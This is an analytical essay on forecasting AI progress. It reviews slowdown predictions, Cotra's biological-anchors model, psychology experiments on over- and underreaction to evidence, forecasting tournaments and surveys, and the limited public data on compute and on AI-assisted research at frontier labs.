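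The other objection is to the 10,000-fold figure, which Ord read from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis. A better training method can also change the slope. In one set of smaller experiments, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one. Doubling the slope would reduce the 10,000-fold increase to a hundredfold one.

### Did the slowdown come?

By late 2026, general measures of capability showed no slowdown. GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 about 13 months later. That gain of roughly 15 points a year is close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI had measured since the first reasoning models. If the best models had gone back to gaining 6 points a year at the start of 2026, the top score would have been about 160.

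METR's assessment suggests that progress at Anthropic has sped up. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single step up at Mythos Preview, with no other change in pace. Including its unreleased models makes that reading hard to sustain and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times, but neither reading is consistent with a slowdown.

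The specific prediction of seven-month doublings is harder to check, because METR's time horizon measurements became unreliable above 16 hours just as the forecast began to matter. The strongest evidence in its favour is Naam's finding that horizons on OpenAI's internal work grew more slowly than extrapolations implied. But that finding covers four months and a different kind of work, and horizons can grow more slowly than forecast without growing more slowly than before. The prediction could still come true, since it didn't expect a full return to seven-month doublings until 2027.

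Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses research done by AI, an input that Epoch AI and Ord had left out of their calculations. METR's investigators thought that automation probably explained most of why Anthropic was still improving at the faster pace. Anthropic redacted their reasons, and Cotra, who works at METR but not on that project, had not seen them. She worked out how much AI would have to help researchers for the claim to be true.

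Suppose that algorithms normally supply 60% of the growth in effective compute and training compute the other 40%. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the overall pace means that the contribution from algorithms has to rise from 60 to 160, or 2.7 times. Cotra's own range is about 2 to 3 times. Better algorithms in turn require both research labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labour:

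pace of algorithmic progress = constant × √(labour × experimental compute)

Labour would then have to increase 4- to 9-fold. Sustaining the new pace takes more labour than starting it, because ideas get harder to find. Cotra estimates about tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

Staff may well overestimate such gains. If the twelvefold figure is right, progress would be 2.7 times as fast under Greenblatt's April conversion from productivity to pace, and 1.6 times as fast under Anthropic's. METR's central estimate of a doubling lies between the two. AI research could therefore plausibly account for most of the acceleration, but the public evidence can't confirm it. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

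Larger pre-training runs may also have helped, since Mythos Preview was probably much bigger than its predecessors. So Ord could be right that reinforcement learning gives poor returns but wrong that developers had few other ways to turn compute into capability. Companies don't publish how they divide their compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

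### Biological anchors

Small errors in the growth of an input matter more over decades. The best-known example is a draft report that Cotra wrote in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. She estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In simplified form, the condition was:

S(t) × H(t) × A(t) ≥ R

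S is what a developer will spend on the largest training run in year t, H is the number of operations a dollar buys, and A is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020. R is the number of operations that training would take with 2020 algorithms. Cotra estimated R from several biological comparisons, or anchors. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs by adulthood, around 10^24 operations, which she adjusted upward because artificial systems might learn less efficiently. The highest was all the computation in the nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors, around 10^41. She gave most of the weight to estimates in between, based on training a neural network about as powerful as the brain. The median date was around 2050.

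Nobody can score that date yet, but later measurements do test the growth rates behind it.

| | Cotra's assumption in 2020 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run in 2025 | about $1 billion, enough for a few times 10^26 operations | over 10^26 operations by May 2025 |
| Growth in training compute | about 1.9-fold a year after 2025 | fivefold a year from 2020 to early 2026 |
| Compute needed for a given performance | halves every two to three years | halves about every eight months |

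The figure for 2025 was good, especially since GPT-3, the largest language model when she wrote, had taken only about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. She forecast slower growth after 2025 because she assumed that spending would double every two years and the price of compute would halve every two and a half. Epoch AI's fivefold rate mostly describes the years before 2025, so it doesn't directly contradict this assumption, but by 2026 there was little sign of such a sharp slowdown.

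Cotra's larger error was underestimating algorithmic progress. OpenAI researchers had just estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress towards transformative AI, partly because researchers had no target as clear to optimise for. Halving the compute needed every two and a half years makes algorithms 4 times as efficient after five years. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues later estimated a halving every eight months for language models, which makes them about 180 times as efficient over the same period. At the growth rates Cotra assumed after 2025, effective compute would take more than four years to make up the difference.

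The error keeps growing after that. Suppose a milestone needs a million times more effective compute than developers have today. At Cotra's rates for compute and algorithms, it is about 15 years away. If better algorithms instead halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, it is about 8 years away. If compute also keeps growing fivefold a year, it is just over 5 years away. These figures assume that compute and algorithms are independent, which Gundlach and colleagues' experiments give some reason to doubt.

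In a 2022 retrospective, two years after her report, Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She had lowered the bar somewhat, from transforming the economy directly to automating the research that would lead there. She had also become more confident that developers could train such a system mostly on short tasks, which would need far less compute. The writer Scott Alexander revisited the report in 2026 and identified its low estimate of algorithmic progress as the main reason its date looked too late. He credited much of the rest of the framework.

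By the spring of 2026, Cotra's dates had become much earlier still. Redwood Research gives her median for AI research "parity" as early 2030. Parity is the point at which a leading AI company would do better to dismiss all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. Her median for the whole chain of production behind AI, including mining and manufacturing, was mid-2032. These milestones differ from the one in her original report, so the change from 2050 is not purely a correction of the old model.

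### Sorting the errors by cause

| Forecast | Outcome | Main cause of the error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 would repeat the leap to GPT-4 | A much smaller gain | Wrong size of effect |
| Horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025 | Reached in February 2026, by METR's central estimate | Wrong timing |
| Progress would slow as reinforcement learning caught up with pre-training | No slowdown in the ECI by September 2026 | Probably a substitute input, research done by AI |
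| Compute would stop buying much more capability after one last jump | Larger pre-training runs probably brought further gains | Probably a relaxed constraint |
| Transformative AI around 2050 | Cotra's median fell to 2040 within two years | Wrong growth rate for algorithms, which made their effect too small |

While a trend is still rising, it is hard to tell whether a forecast was wrong about the size of an increase or its timing. On METR's original tasks, the eight-hour forecast was too high by a factor of 3.5 in August 2025, which is equivalent to being about six months early. Someone who saw only the August result might conclude that reinforcement learning has little effect and lower every later forecast, when moving the predicted date back would have been enough. Greenblatt's revised forecast erred in this direction.

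A trend can continue because one input substitutes for another or because a constraint is relaxed, and the reason affects what to expect next. If larger pre-training runs replaced the gains from reinforcement learning, progress still depends on how fast compute grows, and a slowdown in that growth would eventually slow progress. If research done by AI replaced them, better models help produce their successors, and progress could speed up even if compute grows steadily. The ECI would look much the same in both cases for the first year.

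The slowdown arguments were right in many ways about reinforcement learning itself. Its growth of tenfold every four months could not have lasted, whatever the exact returns. Their weak point was inferring overall progress from one input, which also requires forecasting how developers will use their money and staff once that input stops yielding gains. Developers have a strong incentive to find something else that works, so a forecaster should expect some of the lost progress to come from other sources. One year without a slowdown is too short a record to show how much.

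## Do forecasters give recent results too much weight?

When Greenblatt moved his forecasts later after GPT-5, he gave too much weight to one disappointing result. Forecasters more often warn each other about giving too much weight to a run of good results. Psychologists have studied how people respond to new evidence in experiments with coins, urns and cards, where they can calculate how much each piece of evidence should change someone's mind. People in these experiments overreact to some evidence and underreact to other evidence, depending largely on how reliable it is.

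### Striking evidence and reliable evidence

Amos Tversky and Dale Griffin asked 16 Stanford students to imagine a coin that lands on one side in three spins out of five, without saying which side. The students saw 12 samples of between 3 and 33 spins, always with more heads than tails, and judged the chance that the coin favoured heads. If both possibilities start out equally likely, the right answer depends only on how many more heads than tails there are:

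odds that the coin favours heads = (3/2)^(heads − tails)

Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, gives the students' answers. In these four samples, heads led by five each time.

| Sample | Share of heads | Correct answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 heads, 0 tails | 100% | 88% | 92.5% |
| 7 heads, 2 tails | 78% | 88% | 77% |
| 11 heads, 6 tails | 65% | 88% | 64.5% |
| 19 heads, 14 tails | 58% | 88% | 60% |

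The share of heads affected the students' answers almost six times as much as the number of spins did, though the two should have counted equally. A forecaster with the same habit would find five results in a row above the trend very convincing and would hardly notice a long series that ran slightly but persistently above it.

Another of their experiments tested how people use base rates by telling 40 students how likely each coin was to favour heads before showing them ten spins. For a coin with a one-in-ten chance of favouring heads, eight heads should have raised the chance to 55%, but the median answer was 80%. For a coin with a nine-in-ten chance, five heads and five tails should have left it at 90%, but the median answer was 60%. If forecasters do the same, they will be too quick to infer a jump where jumps are rare and too slow where they are common.

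The original experiment was small, and the students only imagined the spins. Antoniou, Harrison and colleagues (2015), in *Information Characteristics and Errors in Expectations*, ran a similar one in Durham, England, with 111 people who watched real dice rolls and bet real money on them. People still responded more to striking small samples than to equally informative large ones, but the average gap was 6 percentage points after adjusting for their dislike of risk (12 without the adjustment), compared with about 21 in the original. With the adjustment, the researchers found no overreaction. When the correct answer was 88%, people's estimates were 18 points too low after the small samples and 25 points too low after the large ones.

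### Detecting a change of regime

A forecaster of AI progress has to judge whether the pace has changed, a problem that doesn't arise with a coin, whose bias is fixed. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, designed an experiment around this problem. A computer drew balls from an urn of mostly red balls. Before each draw, it might switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue ones. After each draw, participants estimated the probability that the switch had already happened.

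The 40 participants each completed 18 rounds of ten draws. They always knew how different the urns were and the chance of a switch before each draw, which ranged from 2% to 20%. The most similar pair of urns had 60% and 40% red balls, and the most different had 90% and 10%. Both facts greatly affect what the same draws imply. If the first two balls are blue, the chance that a switch has already happened is 7% with the similar urns and rare switches but 96% with the different urns and frequent switches.

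Participants adjusted for these differences, but not enough. Massey and Wu calculated the chances of a switch and the strength of evidence per ball that would have made participants' answers correct.

| | Actual value | Value implied by the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a switch before each draw, most stable system | 2% | 3.4% |
| Chance of a switch before each draw, least stable system | 20% | 10% |
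| Increase in the odds from a blue ball, most similar urns | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| Increase in the odds from a blue ball, most different urns | 9 times | 5.6 times |

People were therefore most likely to overreact when changes were rare and the evidence was noisy, and most likely to underreact when changes were common and the evidence was clear. This pattern is relative, though. People underreacted in 11 of the 12 systems, as measured by how far they revised their answers after each blue ball.

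Practice weakens this pattern only slightly. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) gave each of 240 students 20 rounds with the same urns and the same chance of a switch, and told them after every round when the switch had occurred. Students improved in some systems with clear evidence but not at all in others. Forecasters of AI progress get much less practice, because a question about next year's scores takes a year to settle.

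### Weak and strong signals

Earlier experiments had rarely used very weak evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) tested 500 participants on 16 strengths of evidence, covering the full range from weak to strong. A computer picked one of two decks at random and drew a card from it, and participants estimated the probability that the card came from each deck. If the card's suit makes up 55% of one deck and 45% of the other, the correct probability for the first deck is 55%.

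The researchers measured the strength of the evidence, S, as the log-odds of the right answer, and found that people responded as if it were

perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76

Because the exponent is below 1, people exaggerate weak evidence and discount strong evidence. The formula gives these typical answers:

| Correct answer | 52% | 55% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
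| Typical answer | 53% | 56% | 61% | 72% | 83% | 88% |

The crossover is at about 64%. People treated the weakest cards as roughly twice as informative as they were, although the errors were tiny in percentage points. Such errors matter to someone who follows a steady stream of minor news and adjusts a little each time. People also gave three cards less weight than a single card that should have moved them just as far, but every participant saw the single cards first and may have grown more cautious.

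Augenblick and colleagues found a similar pattern where more money was at stake. They examined betting-market prices for more than 20,000 sporting events and 4 million daily prices of options on the American stock market. On average, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was weak evidence about it, and too little when the outcome was close and news was strong evidence.

### What this predicts about AI forecasts

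These experiments suggest that the same forecaster could both overreact and underreact. If the pace of AI progress has a 30% chance of changing each year, roughly the rate in the AI record, then someone who checks one new result a month faces about a 3% chance of a change with each result. Each measured time horizon could also be off by a factor of two. This resembles Massey and Wu's stable, noisy systems, where people are most prone to overreact. Someone who looks at a whole year of results faces a 30% chance of a change and has much clearer evidence, which is closer to the conditions where people underreact.

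This suggests that forecasters will overreact to a single surprising model and underreact to a year in which model after model beats the old trend. The prediction is tentative because participants in the experiments knew how often changes occurred, whereas the 30% figure comes from a single event. Forecasters can also fit curves to the data instead of relying on intuition.

### Surveys and tournaments

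In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records on shorter-term questions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes their forecasts for the first advanced AI system. To qualify, a single system had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a difficult Atari game quickly. The superforecasters' median date was 2060, and their 90% interval began in 2035. The experts' median was 2046.

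Some teams in the tournament cited impressive recent progress as a reason to expect AI sooner. The counterargument was that this "anchors too much on the recent past". Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Forecasters were worried about overreacting, but the dates they were forecasting are too distant to show much about whether they were right. Their answers also depended heavily on wording. Superforecasters gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed by 2050, but in a follow-up survey that defined AGI differently, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070.

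Forecasts for a single year are easier to check. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to predict the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of that year. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the actual scores.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | After o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
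| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | no change | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | no change | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two medians were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Measured in log-odds, the respondents expected about half of the gain that occurred on Cybench and three-quarters of the gain on OSWorld. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected twice the gain that followed o3. Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained the result, close to the 80% expected from good calibration, but five questions are too few to establish that the forecasters were well calibrated. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing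 its analysis, so the share of ranges containing that result may now be lower.

The misses don't all reflect how people weighed recent results. On Cybench, some respondents ignored the existing trend, while others thought companies would withhold high scores to avoid revealing dangerous hacking skills. The sample was also unusual, because the AI Digest recruited mainly through X and its newsletter, and half the respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even this group expected leading AI companies' combined annualised revenue to reach only $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion.

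Forecasters on LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, did worse. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts by the panel's experts, superforecasters and members of the public with his own, which he made after joining in August 2025.

| Question | Typical forecast | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
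| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | mostly below 32% | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | well below 23% | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |

On the first two questions, models passed Todd's forecasts a year early. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Their six-month predictions tended to come true in six to 18 months.

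The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey that asked when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. The error is weak evidence about streaks, because the researchers had no series of results on unsolved problems to extend.

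### Were the forecasts too low for their evidence?

The forecasts that Todd reviews cover much the same period, when progress was faster than the long trend. If progress had slowed to that trend in 2025, many of the same forecasters would have seemed too optimistic. Their errors on mathematics, programming and revenue probably share a cause, so they aren't independent evidence of bias. Professional forecasters' earlier underestimate of progress on the MATH benchmark, in Steinhardt's contest, is somewhat more independent because it involved a different jump.

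A fairer test compares each forecast with what the available results implied when the forecaster made it. Todd's FrontierMath forecast looks too low even by this standard. OpenAI's o4-mini had scored about 27% in April 2025, so his forecast of 32% at the end of 2026 allowed for only five more points in 20 months, assuming the scores are comparable. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated how fast scores can rise in percentage points when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster can make that mistake about the shape of the curve even after correctly judging the underlying rate of progress.

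His other explanation does concern the pace. In early 2025, he didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue or fade, so his forecasts often fell halfway between those outcomes. Starting from a time horizon of one hour in February 2025, doubling every seven months gives 9 hours at the end of 2026, and doubling every four months gives 45. The halfway point on a logarithmic scale is 20 hours.

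This was a reasonable forecast for someone who thought the two trends equally likely, even though it would be off by a factor of more than two whichever trend continued. A narrow range around the middle would be a mistake, because it would exclude both of the most likely outcomes. Todd says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

Cotra's forecast from January 2026 is a clearer case of underreaction. The long trend implied just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent progress might have been faster, Cotra raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. At the recent pace, doubling every four months from Opus 4.5's five hours, the figure would have reached nearly 50 hours. So she gave that pace less than a 20% chance of continuing, and on a logarithmic scale her median was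 about a fifth to a quarter of the way from the long trend's figure to the recent pace's.

She had more evidence for the fast trend than Todd had a year earlier, since Claude Opus 4.5 was almost exactly where a four-month doubling would have put it. But that measurement had a wide margin of error, and METR didn't publish the revised tasks, which were the strongest evidence against the slow trend, until two weeks after her forecast. She was a capable forecaster who had come third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey.

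By March, after METR had measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she thought her median was much too low. She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but she was persuaded by the fact that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once. Each of those tasks was estimated to take a person more than eight hours. She had also seen AI agents build a web browser and a C compiler from detailed instructions.

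Her new guess was over 100 hours by the end of the year, at least four times her January median. This was in line with the recent trend. Going from 12 hours in February to 100 in December takes a doubling about every 107 days, which is between METR's estimates of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. She didn't extrapolate the latest jump, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which would have given nearly 500 hours if growth had continued at the same rate. METR can't measure horizons that long reliably, so it may never be possible to score the new forecast properly.

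### Cases that look like overreaction

The clearest example is the FrontierMath question in the AI Digest survey. The survey was still open when the announcement of o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 25%, so Epoch AI could compare forecasts made before and after it. The median forecast went from about 30% below the eventual result to about 10% above it. One striking result had led people to expect slightly too much, as the coin experiment would suggest.

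The new evidence from o3 still made the median more accurate. Part of the overshoot may also have come from the evidence itself. The 25% score came from OpenAI's own test, while the final result came from Epoch AI's, where o3's best score was about 19%. Forecasters who took OpenAI's figure at face value could have responded to it sensibly and still ended up too high.

In Epoch AI's analysis, the researcher also admits to having given o3 too much weight. In May 2025, the researcher expected the best score to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and still thinks a forecast of 75% would have been defensible. About three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level, which seemed to put them within reach. The best score was 40.7%. The error therefore involved the researcher's judgement of how hard the problems were, as well as the weight given to o3.

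On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was seven points too high. Some respondents argued that scores usually rise quickly once a benchmark reaches the steep part of its curve, and that companies were training models specifically for this benchmark. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right but doesn't know why progress was slower than forecast. It thinks chance may explain the miss and doubts that forecasters should learn much from it.

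### Dates that moved later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, have for years published the dates when they expect AI milestones. Here AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

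| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | AGI | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
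| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

During 2025, several other forecasters who publish their dates also pushed them later, and in the first months of 2026 they moved them earlier. These changes don't necessarily mean that they all gave the latest news too much weight.

The reasons Kokotajlo and Lifland gave only partly support this. In 2025, Lifland moved his date later because he and his colleagues had corrected errors in their forecasting model and because of evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. He then moved it later again because the group had built a new model. Kokotajlo said in November that events were going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. Some of the revisions therefore came from changes in method, which can move a forecast a long way even when AI progress has not been surprising.

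Benchmark results had more influence in 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) give four reasons for the earlier dates in the April forecasts. They had adopted METR's revised tasks and added results for three new models. They had also shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

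The last of these is the most likely overreaction, since a single model changed his view of how hard the goal was. If horizons doubled every four months, cutting the required horizon to a third would bring the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his total revision. This is approximate because the group's model allows the doubling time to change.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were more cautious about a similar jump. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they used surveys of Anthropic's staff to estimate how quickly AI's usefulness to programmers was growing. The staff's estimate of how much AI sped up their work had risen from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, so the gain beyond normal speed had doubled about every two months. Because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend, they lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half months.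 Kokotajlo used five months in his own forecast, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. His forecast date moved slightly earlier, but by much less than the raw survey answers would have implied.

### Why a reversal doesn't prove overreaction

If a forecaster uses every piece of evidence correctly, nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision, because a forecaster who could foresee it would already have made it. Good forecasts therefore change direction often. If each revision is equally likely to go up or down, a series of five will include at least one reversal 94% of the time.

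Augenblick and colleagues use a better test, based on two quantities. One is movement, the sum of the squared changes in a forecaster's probability, p. The other is uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and falls to zero when the answer is known. For a forecaster who learns correctly from evidence, the two are linked:

average total movement = average fall in uncertainty

A forecaster who overreacts changes their forecast too much for how much they learn, and one who underreacts changes it too little. In these invented examples, three forecasters start at 50% on a question that eventually resolves as yes.

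| Forecasts over time | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 35%, 60%, then yes | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| 50%, 20%, 80%, then yes | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90%, then yes | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The first forecaster reverses direction but moves almost exactly as much as expected. The second moves twice as much, and the third, who never reverses, moves far too little. But a good forecaster's movement equals the fall in uncertainty only on average, so one who happened to see misleading evidence first could produce even the second record. Detecting a bias requires many questions with known answers.

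Kokotajlo and Lifland's revisions don't provide that. They are two colleagues using closely related models to forecast the same few milestones, none of which had arrived when they published the August update. Their published medians are also dates rather than probabilities. If someone thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, their median moves a year later with every year that passes without AGI. This effect explains some of the drift in 2025, but Kokotajlo's median moved by more than three years in about one year.

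A long run of revisions in the same direction would be more suspicious than a reversal, because it suggests that the forecaster keeps underreacting to new evidence. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier in both April and August 2026. Two revisions are weak evidence of underreaction, because they would go in the same direction half the time even if each were equally likely to go either way.

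## Can outsiders still see the inputs?

An input can change long before capability does and still be useless to a forecaster who can't observe it. What matters is how much of the lead remains when the news gets out:

warning time = date of the first public result − date when outsiders learn of the input

Suppose a developer commits the compute for a training run nine months before the model's first public score. Staff who know about the run have nine months' warning. If outsiders can't estimate the compute until three months after the score appears, they can use it to help explain the result but not to predict it.

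### Seven systems with both numbers

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast capability milestones and found that the public record could not support the forecast without strong extra assumptions. He had selected 62 AI systems released up to 12 August 2026 and checked which ones had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. His counts imply this breakdown, where "open-weight" means that anyone can download the trained model:

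| | Both | Compute only | Time horizon only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 closed systems | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| 35 open-weight systems | 0 | 35 | 0 |

None of the closed systems from 2026 had a compute estimate, so the seven systems with both a compute estimate and a measured horizon are all older. To learn how horizons respond to compute, a forecaster can study those seven, or study open-weight models and estimate their horizons some other way. Whitfill and colleagues mostly took the second approach, inferring horizons from benchmark scores.

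A forecaster can learn little from a line through seven points. Costa notes that the seven systems cluster in time, and that even a smooth fit would not show whether compute, algorithms, data, inference or a change in testing had caused the gains. Whether a compute estimate exists depends on the developer, the release date and whether the model's weights are open, so the missing figures are not missing at random. A forecaster who applies the old relationship to today's leading models assumes that it still holds for systems whose compute is unknown.

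The record of results also has a weakness, because most of it comes from one source. METR's time horizon project supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative findings in the audit. By a standard measure of concentration, the findings are less diverse than if they had come equally from two sources. A flaw in METR's tasks would therefore affect most of the evidence.

Costa also compared seven systems that METR measured on both its old and new tasks. A doubling of the horizon on the old tasks corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new ones, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 2.6. This further suggests that part of the apparent speedup in METR's revised series came from the change of tasks.

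The audit covers a chosen sample, so the share of all closed systems that lack a compute estimate may differ from 19 of 27. It also covers only public evidence. Developers may have far more complete records of their own models, which would help only their own forecasts.

### Chips, prices and revenue

Without compute figures, outsiders can look for something that correlates with compute. Data centres are the earliest sign, because they take a long time to build and are hard to hide. OpenAI has disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converts to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Nvidia chips widely used to train AI models. Epoch AI also knows a lot about xAI's data centres but is less certain about Anthropic's.

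Capacity sets an upper limit on a training run but doesn't reveal its size. The compute used in a run is:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × duration

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision developers usually use for training. A run on 100,000 of them would use about 1.6 × 10^26 operations if it lasted 60 days at 30% utilisation, or 5.2 × 10^26 if it lasted 120 days at 50%. That difference corresponds to about 5 ECI points, or more than four months of recent progress, at the slope Ho and colleagues measured in Llama models. The uncertainty is larger in practice because outsiders rarely know how many of its chips a company uses for one model. Worldwide chip sales are an even weaker guide, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers.

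Chip rental prices track how scarce chips are and respond faster than construction. A sudden rise could mean that developers are expanding their experiments, but prices would also rise if more customers were using existing models or if chip production fell behind. Prices can also fail to reflect a large expansion if a developer owns its chips or agreed a price for them years earlier. A price change is therefore worth investigating, but it isn't enough on its own to indicate a jump.

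Revenue comes after the model that earns it but before the compute it pays for. Todd argues that revenue tends to understate how valuable models are, because competition from open-source models holds prices down. For a forecaster of inputs, the loose link between revenue and spending is a bigger problem. A company can buy chips with investors' money long before it has the revenue, or earn more by finding new customers for a model that hasn't improved.

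None of these substitutes measures algorithmic progress, and Epoch AI warns that different statistical assumptions could change some public estimates of it nearly tenfold.

### Asking the staff

Surveys of employees measure the research labour supplied by AI, an input that the other substitutes miss. They can also give early warning, since staff use new models before the public does. But people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

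Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 at Anthropic reported a median speedup of 2 times and a mean of over 3 times, according to a post by the forum user wunan. A few very high answers pulled up the mean, so using it instead of the median raises the estimate by more than half. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. It also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

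A survey question about productivity can be unclear. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt gives the fourfold figure from the Mythos survey a precise meaning. Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all its AI assistance if every technical employee could instead work four times as fast at everything, including meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding. By this definition, someone who used to spend half the day coding and now codes four times as fast is only 1.6 times as productive.

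Counting output avoids relying on people's impressions but is no more accurate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Redwood Research guessed that engineers could be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

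Repeated surveys could still be useful if a company asked the same people the same questions each time. If staff always overestimated their speedup by the same factor, the percentage growth in their answers would still be accurate. Anthropic's published figures don't form such a series, because some come from heavy users and others from informal reports.

Anthropic has begun to publish more. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it allocates compute. The company also plans to embed outside evaluators to monitor such figures. These figures are closer to what a forecaster needs than any of the substitutes, but they cover only one company, which decides what to measure.

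### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had already carried out an assessment of this kind. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with a combined effort of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

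In conclusions published on 5 November, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence was that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. When METR varied its method, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so a reasonable choice of method could remove nearly all of the acceleration. Anthropic's benchmarks were also increasingly saturated.

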